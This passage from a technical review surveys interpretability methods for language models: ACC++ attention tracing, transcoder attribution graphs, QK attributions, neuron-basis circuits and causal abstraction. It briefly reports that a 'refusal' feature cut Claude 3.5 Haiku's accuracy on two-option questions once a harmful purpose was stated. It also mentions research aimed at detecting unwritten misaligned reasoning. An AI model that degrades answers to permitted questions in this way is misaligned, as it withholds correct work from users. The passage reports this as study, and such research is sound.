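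Merullo and colleagues then started from the dominant piece of head 7.9 and looked for heads that wrote into it or read from it. Much of the IOI circuit stood out. Tracing from a partial hypothesis in this way requires only one component known to matter, and no prompts. But they chose the starting piece because they already knew the circuit, and they judged the result by eye.

The weights also contain connections that the model does not use on a given task. Of the heads not previously linked to head 9.9, head 8.3 had the highest composition score with it. But deleting the piece responsible for that score lowered 9.9's preference for the right name on IOI by less than 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. On other text, 8.3 attended to plausible continuations, for example from "eating" back to "pork", but attempts to steer 9.9 through this connection gave inconsistent results.

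The method failed on the connection from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, one of the best understood in the model. No piece stood out there. The method also does not work directly on models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single $\Omega$ describes the head.

### Sparse attention decomposition

Franco and Crovella applied the same decomposition to a model while it processed a prompt. They found that the directions that matter change with the input, which a score computed from weights alone cannot show.

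For each attention event, they computed the 64 terms of the score, one per direction. A few terms were usually large and positive, and the rest roughly cancelled. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, treating it as noise, which typically left 20 directions or fewer, and often two or three. The pattern also held on 256 passages of general text, so it was not specific to IOI.

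The number of directions each head used matched what researchers already believed about the heads. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one direction. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 consistently used about six.

To find the upstream sources, they measured how much each earlier head wrote into the directions that were kept, $S$. On the destination side, the contribution of a head with output $o$ was

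$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o$$

They kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for 70% of the total contribution, then repeated the procedure for each of those heads. They traced a head only if it gave more than half its attention to one token. They ignored attention to the first token of the prompt, which heads often attend to when they have no information to move.

A trace of 256 IOI prompts from the three Name Movers recovered many of the known connections. When only the most frequent edges were kept, 52% of the heads in the graph belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the graph included 69% of that circuit's heads. The trace also followed the Name Movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside, and showed that the Name Movers used features that heads in very early layers had added to the correct name.

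Franco and Crovella tested individual edges by subtracting the signal from the residual stream or adding a second copy of it. With a few exceptions, subtracting it hurt the model's performance on IOI and adding it helped. The changes to the residual stream were very small, with the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after generally above 0.999.

The contribution formula's weakness is that it measures the effect on the score of one pair of tokens and ignores the competing tokens. For the toy head, it gives A about 1.4, B 4 and C about −0.1. B alone exceeds 70% of the total, so the rule would keep only B, even though B makes no difference to the attention.

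### Attention-causal communication

The next version, known as ACC, dealt with competition between tokens. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for signals with a provable causal relationship to attention. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, also by Franco and Crovella, states the problem as finding the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

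The softmax makes this hard, because it does not split into separate contributions. ACC replaces it with a linear stand-in called relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

$$A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \le d,\; j \ne s} A'_{dj}$$

A token that gets more than an equal share of the attention has positive relative attention. ACC first selects the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the total relative attention, then the smallest set of upstream contributions into those directions. The toy head's relative attention is 5, with 4 from A, 1 from C and none from B.

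ACC could also explain the attention to first tokens that the 2024 traces had left out. Franco and Crovella found "control signals" that cause this attention. The signals are written at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

Unlike the softmax, relative attention gives every competing token the same weight. If the toy example had a third token with a score of −10, and a component lowered that score to −20, the relative attention on "Mary" would rise by 5, as much as A and C produced together. But the actual attention on "Mary" would barely change, because the third token was already getting almost none. A trace based on relative attention can therefore include components that had almost no effect on where the head attended.

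### How ACC++ builds a circuit

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, works with the softmax itself. It also transforms the vectors entering each head so that a single $\Omega$ is valid at every position, even in models with RoPE. The full procedure needs one ordinary run of the model and then goes as follows:

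1. **Choose an output direction**, such as the one that raises the correct answer's logit, and find the components that write directly along it. Each attention head among them supplies an event to explain, namely that it attended from $d$ to $s$.
2. **List the candidate signals.** Every upstream component paired with every singular direction is one candidate. For head 9.9, that makes 118 components times 64 directions, or 7,552 candidates on the query side alone.
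3. **Score each candidate** by its influence on the attention weight after the softmax, using a technique called integrated gradients.
4. **Remove candidates greedily.** Delete the highest-scoring one, recompute the attention weight, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The deleted candidates become edges in the circuit.
5. **Move upstream.** Where a deleted candidate came from another attention head, repeat the analysis on that head's own attention.

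ACC++ performs steps 2 to 4 separately for the destination token, which supplies the query, and the source tokens, which supply the keys. For the sources, it removes a component's contribution along $v_k$ from all source tokens at once, because a component that writes the same thing at every source token doesn't make the head favor any of them.

Integrated gradients works by scaling all the scores up gradually from zero, where every token gets equal attention, to their real values. At each point it measures how much the candidate is changing the attention weight, and it adds up the results. If $C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ at stage $t$, then, again without the scaling constant,

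$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_{j \le d} C_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt$$

The term in brackets compares what the candidate gives the chosen token with what it gives the tokens currently receiving attention. A token with almost no attention has little effect on this comparison, which removes the fault in relative attention. For the toy head, A scores 0.39, C's signal in direction 1 scores 0.10, and the other signals score zero. The total, 0.49, equals the rise in attention on "Mary" from 50% to 99%.

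The threshold is $\tau = k/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head could attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues used 2.5 for IOI. With 15 tokens available, a head then counts as attending to any token that gets more than about 17% of its attention. They chose the range based on the shape of the attention weight distribution and describe it as a heuristic.

The choice of threshold affects what the circuit contains. With a threshold of 75%, the search on the toy head would stop after removing A, and with 60% it would also remove C. Removing the signals it finds is enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold, but the attention may also have depended on others. If two signals are both needed to keep the weight above the threshold, the search stops after removing one and leaves the other out of the graph.

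The resulting circuits are much smaller than ACC's. These are the average sizes for IOI:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

On a task where Gemma-2 2B has to supply a gendered pronoun, the average fell from 806 edges with ACC to 7 with ACC++. Removing the components on the shorter lists still breaks the attention, so many of the components in the ACC traces weren't needed to break it. The ACC++ circuits match published circuits about as well as the ACC circuits do. Most of the ACC++ signals use a single singular direction, which makes them easier to describe.

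### Labels added after the trace

None of these steps requires saying what a head does, so a wrong label cannot lead the search away from a real input. Franco and colleagues automated the labelling, which comes last. For each signal, they searched 10,000 texts for the pairs of tokens that matched it most strongly. A language model read the top 40 examples and wrote a short description. They then gave another model 20 of those examples mixed with 20 random ones, and it judged which fitted the description. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones.

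By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had a usable description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, compared with 50% for guessing. The 20 strong examples also came from the 40 that the first model used to write the description, so the test does not show that a description holds on new text or for weaker matches. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

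A description can still add information that the graph lacks. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 received a label that amounts to "the second item in a parallel pair". This connection carries the position signal, which Kissane and colleagues tied to the word "and". The signal's strongest matches elsewhere included computer code in which a `y` coordinate follows an `x` with no such "and" present, which suggests that the signal is more general.

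### Circuits that change with the prompt

Because ACC++ produces a separate circuit for every prompt, researchers can check whether a model always solves a task the same way. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 IOI prompts, with 15 wordings and two orders of names. In one order the correct name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary … John gave"). They represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with singular directions, measured how much each pair of sets overlapped, and grouped similar circuits.

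GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not consistently follow either name order or wording. The groups were easier to separate when the comparison included directions than when it included only heads and MLPs, so a list of components would have hidden part of the variation.

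In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives different signals. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item of a pair, head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends where the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, the "second item" description cannot apply. The labels are much vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", and it is unclear from them how the model picks out the name.

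It is less certain that these are two separate mechanisms. The groups' query-side signals into 9.9 have negative cosine similarity with each other, so they point in partly opposite directions. Merullo and colleagues had found that opposite multiples of one vector make 9.9 avoid the first name or the second. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from one channel carrying opposite values.

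Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language within each template. The model reused many of the same components across languages, but the signals between them changed. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and circuit distance. However, this correlation is weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them.

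### What the traces leave out

These methods require only an output direction, an attention event, a threshold, and the assumption that singular directions are meaningful units. They explain where heads attend, but not what information heads copy through their values, so an upstream component that changes only what a head copies will not appear as an edge. In the IOI circuit, patching showed that the values were the most important input to the S-Inhibition Heads. An attention trace can find the components that contribute to those values only if they also affected some head's attention.

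These methods also do not trace back through MLPs. The 2024 traces ignored MLPs, while ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but does not trace what caused the MLP to write it. For example, Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". At "is", the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal that causes head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace does not show why the MLP wrote that signal, although much of the model's reasoning may have happened before that step.

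One way to close these gaps is to split attention scores between learned features instead of singular directions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) does this to add attention to attribution graphs. Another way is to follow every kind of input at once. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which starts from an output or any chosen component and passes credit backwards. At an MLP, it divides the credit among the neurons, then among the upstream components that determined each neuron's input. At an attention head, it gives a third of the credit each to the query, the keys and the values. This equal split is a convention, so it does not measure which of the three mattered most.

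On 100 IOI prompts, UNPACK recovered the three connections that Wang and colleagues had described in most detail, including which input (query, key or value) each one uses. The S-Inhibition Heads ranked first among the attention heads feeding the Name Movers' queries, but only tenth among those feeding their keys. The Duplicate Token Heads ranked first among the heads feeding the S-Inhibition Heads' values, which an attention trace would miss.

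Chen and colleagues left the first layer (layer 0) out of these rankings because its components received high credit on every prompt. They compared the results with prompts in which no name repeats, which removes the task. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the inputs to the heads they normally feed, while layer 0 components appeared about as often as before. The layer 0 components therefore contributed to the computation, but not in a way specific to IOI. ACC++ tests its signals more directly, by removing them and recomputing the attention, but a head that attends in the same way on every prompt would also pass that test. Distinguishing task-specific contributions from general ones requires a contrasting prompt, which single-run methods were meant to make unnecessary.

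## Tracing back from labelled features and neurons

Attention traces stop at the MLPs, so ACC++ left part of the Dallas prompt unexplained. Attribution graphs cover the MLPs by breaking them into smaller units called features and calculating how strongly each one affects the next. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate features that promote "Austin". Researchers can calculate the connections but have to guess what each feature represents, so every label in the graph is a partial hypothesis.

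### Replacing the MLPs

Many neurons in an MLP's hidden layer respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. To get units that are easier to label, researchers train a second network, a **transcoder**, to produce the same outputs as the MLP from the same inputs. The transcoder's hidden units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, and training keeps most of them inactive on any given token.

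Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ estimates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model.

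Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't be relied on to explain any particular answer from the original.

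Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed "error nodes", and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scales at their values in the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the error nodes make up any difference, the outputs would match even with a poor transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

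### Working back from the answer

With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature affects later features linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every path from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. The edges into a feature sum to its total input before the threshold. This is the same split that Nanda and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, with features in place of whole heads and MLPs.

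Suppose a feature promoting "Austin" has a total input of 6 (the numbers here are invented). Features labelled "Texas" supply 3, features that promote naming a capital supply 2, "Dallas" features supply 0.5 directly, and error nodes supply the remaining 0.5. A researcher would next list the inputs to the "Texas" features in the same way, and continue back to the words of the prompt. The trace can start from any feature, not just the output. It can't continue past an error node, which has no inputs.

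Relabelling the "Texas" features as "Southern states" wouldn't change these numbers. The calculation includes every active feature regardless of its label, so a wrong label can't exclude a real input the way it could in path patching.

But the edges do depend on the hypothesis that the transcoder's features correspond to steps the model takes. Transcoders are trained to match the MLPs' outputs with few active features, even if they compute those outputs differently. If the model takes three layers to compute something, a cross-layer transcoder might do it with one feature in the first of those layers. The graph would then show a shortcut that does not exist in the model, and relabelling the features would not correct it.

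A full graph is too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behavior by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruning doesn't use labels, but interpreting the remaining graph requires them.

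### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers simplify a pruned graph by merging features that play the same role into a **supernode**. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the initial D mattered on this prompt, so they treated all three as one. The differences might matter on another prompt, so the right grouping depends on what the researcher thinks the features are doing. They grouped features by hand and found a good deal of structure even with imperfect labels.

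Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model instead, at a cost of about five cents for a small graph. The model described each feature from five texts that activated it and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups, without information about the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them.

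The researchers tried this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the language model had not grouped them. In the third, they were missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing the intermediate supernode made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely.

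These questions are a favourable case because the intermediate step is a place name that appears plainly in the feature descriptions. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier. When they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, which a label like "numbers" would not distinguish.

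Patel and colleagues also compared their automated supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model saw a supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged. With the pipeline limited to the 50 most influential features, the model was right 81% of the time for the automated supernodes and 67% for the human ones. This test favours the automated supernodes, because the pipeline formed them from feature descriptions. When the model instead had to recognise texts that activated the features, both kinds scored about 82%.

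### Checking a graph by intervention

To test a graph, researchers change some features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the edges predict. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a supernode's activation. In the addition example, reversing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. This changed the last digit but not the estimate of the sum's size. The new digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, whereas the same reasoning, using 6 + 6, predicts 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the new digit.

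Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns during these tests, so the tests could not reveal effects that work by changing where heads attend. The tests also provide better evidence about what a supernode's features do than about whether its label is accurate. If a supernode labelled "Texas" represented the American South, suppressing it could still make "Austin" less likely.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, designed a harder test for the labels and let attention change. They labelled each feature by checking where it activated on several new prompts about the same concepts. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the new prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", but consistently just before "capital", so they relabelled it as promoting "capital". Their graph of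 the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and they grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published human annotation of the same prompt grouped 21 features into five.

They then tried to make Gemma-2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states, by suppressing features labelled for the original state and amplifying the ones labelled Dallas, Texas or Austin:

| How the researchers chose the features | States for which the answer became "Austin" |
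|---|---|
| Automated supernodes | 40 of 49 |
| Human supernodes for the Dallas prompt | 38 of 49 |
| Features with the most influence in the graph | at most 6 of 49 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 of 49 |

Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the human condition still relied on automated groups for the other states. The most influential features had more total influence on the output than the labelled ones but rarely redirected the answer, so the labels contained information that the influence scores lacked.

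The success rates are generous, because Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and searched for a better strength when the default failed. In a wider comparison, random features given the same allowances never succeeded more than 8% of the time, while the labelled features succeeded on 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of questions about which author created a character. The labelled features did worse on company founders (42%) and painters' first names (19%).

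### How good the labels are

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 features in one layer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2 2B. An SAE is similar to a transcoder, but reconstructs a set of activations instead of imitating the computation that produced them. The explanations came from Delphi, a widely used tool that shows a language model some texts on which a feature was active and asks what they have in common. Of the 50 explanations, 19 (38%) failed:

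| What was wrong | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Listed many tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature mainly predicts the next token | 7 | Missed that a feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Took 89 words to describe dates and times in event announcements |

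The last group is a matter of style, which leaves 16 explanations (32%) that misdescribed the feature. Few were simply false. Most were partly right but, like the labels for attention heads, covered too few inputs or described what activates the feature without saying what it does. The second fault is particularly misleading for someone reading a graph. The label "is" would make the feature that Birardi and Paulo relabelled look like a detail of grammar, when it helps determine the kind of answer.

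The usual scores don't reliably detect these faults. In a detection test, a language model uses an explanation to predict which texts will activate the feature. On 27 features, Delphi's explanations scored 85%, while explanations that human experts wrote after experimenting with the features scored 58%. For one feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, and an expert's version that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations tend to look tidy, but the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. An explanation that allows for the noise is more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply.

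Looking at what a feature connects to can improve its label. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. On a prompt asking for the color of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. Their downstream connections explain the difference. The feature that had no effect feeds features for hexadecimal color codes, while the other feeds features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". On a prompt asking for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature that previously had no effect changed the answer to the code for blue.

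To find these connections across many texts, they used a measure from Ameisen and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s \to t} = V_{st}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

$V_{st}$ measures how far the source writes in the direction the target reads. It is misleading on its own because millions of features share the residual stream, so some pairs have a large $V_{st}$ but are never active together. The fraction corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together.

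Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer when suppressed. They scored its rankings from 0, with the right feature always first, to 1, with it always last, so guessing averages 0.5. Given only texts that activated the features, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, it reached 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the best score is still not good. But a label based only on what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature will do, so a researcher who has traced back to a feature should also trace forward from it before trusting its label.

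### Adding attention to the graph

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they can show that a head moved information from one token to another but not why it attended there. Sometimes the reason it attended there is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" straight to the answer, which showed that the model had attended to that token but not why.

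Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in the missing step with **QK attributions**. These split the attention score between learned features. If the residual stream at the attending position is a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, then

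$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, f_i^\top \Omega\, g_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Each term pairs a feature at one position with a feature at the other, and researchers can read the labels of the largest pairs. They also need to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This is impractical with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The team instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer of heads, but the effects of features through MLPs are no longer linear.

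For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads read at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

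The method also gave a fuller explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions than Lieberum and colleagues had reached in Chinchilla. The relevant heads in Haiku attended to an option when "correct answer" features were active there, and moving those features to another option shifted the model's choice. Anthropic researchers later used the method to study why Haiku gets such questions wrong when the user states a harmful purpose. *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that stating such a purpose lowered Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-option questions from 100% to 48.1%. A "refusal" feature at the attending position interacted with "harm detection" features to reduce attention to the right answer, and suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

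QK attributions explain the score before the softmax, so they can give a high rank to features that raise every token's score equally, as the early attention traces can. Kamath and colleagues can compare the lists for different tokens, but only by hand.

### Tracing with ordinary neurons

Training transcoders and SAEs takes a lot of compute, and their errors leave parts of the model's computation unexplained. Using the model's own neurons avoids both problems, but researchers had generally found that circuits needed far too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this difficulty to how earlier comparisons had been set up.

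Those comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they scored each neuron. The usual method, integrated gradients, needs many passes through the model and can be inaccurate in deep networks. Their alternative, RelP, freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model, much as an attribution graph does, and takes one backward pass:

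$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference in a neuron's activation between a sentence and a contrasting one, and $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. SAE features for the same MLP outputs did not give noticeably smaller circuits. These tests ran on the original model, so they do not depend on the frozen version being accurate. Neurons also remained competitive when the researchers scored them without contrasting sentences, so the method can be used when nobody knows which sentences to contrast.

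Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. The two-step account therefore does not depend on the particular units that a transcoder learns. The agreement results are narrow, though, because a small circuit is not necessarily readable. RelP picks neurons by their effect on the answer, and someone still has to work out what each neuron does.

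### The car circuit

Researchers had moved away from neurons partly because of a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found the circuit in 2019 and published it with colleagues in *Zoom In* the following year. In it, a feature that detected cars connected to a set of dog-detecting neurons in a later layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

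In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew that reading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata points out that no later neurons read the combination. The connections were real, but they reflected ordinary generalisation and composition, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. Olah and Cammarata could have tested their hypothesis by tracing one step forward, because if the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons, something downstream had to retrieve it.

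The essay also reinterprets an InceptionV1 neuron famous for responding to both cats and cars. The neuron turns out to respond to a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the network's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

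Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in modern language models are also readable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons that look like mixtures have often branched out during training. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

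As Cammarata acknowledges, these percentages depend on how many weak activations the audit includes. Parkhamchuk and Payne found explanations hardest to write for weak activations. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that short descriptions can predict when neurons activate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises a finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, but doubts that anyone can tell whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

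*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) independently supports part of the claim. It looks at what neurons write instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated and its automated description doesn't include John, but its effect on the output is simple. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so having readable neurons does not make explanations short.

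Superposition may also still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. If so, researchers could understand individual neurons and still struggle to separate the signals that pass between them.

Other researchers reject the essay's optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a sensible description, while a full account of a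 model would also have to explain how they combine. The case for reading neurons individually is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can yet assemble a full account.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has shifted its priority from understanding a model's mechanisms completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

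## Starting from a guessed variable or algorithm

In some methods, the researcher first guesses what the network computes, such as the sum of two numbers or whether a noun is plural, and then looks for where the network computes it. This reverses the order used in attribution graphs, where researchers find the features first and label them afterwards. The guess may be a whole algorithm or a single intermediate variable. Either way, the guess determines what counts as success in the search, so an error in it can change which parts of the network the search finds.

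### Swapping values inside the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The hypothesis is a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment pairs each variable with some part of the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that activation patching, path patching and several other interpretability methods all fit within this theory.

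Researchers usually test an alignment with **interchange interventions**. They run the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, then run it on $b$ again with the part aligned with variable $X$ set to its value from $s$. This is activation patching, except that the algorithm now predicts the result, because the researcher can make the same swap there. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

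$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of input pairs, and $N_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ and $H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ are the answers of the network and the algorithm after the swap.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail some of these tests. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

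$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network answers "true" when the output is above zero.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

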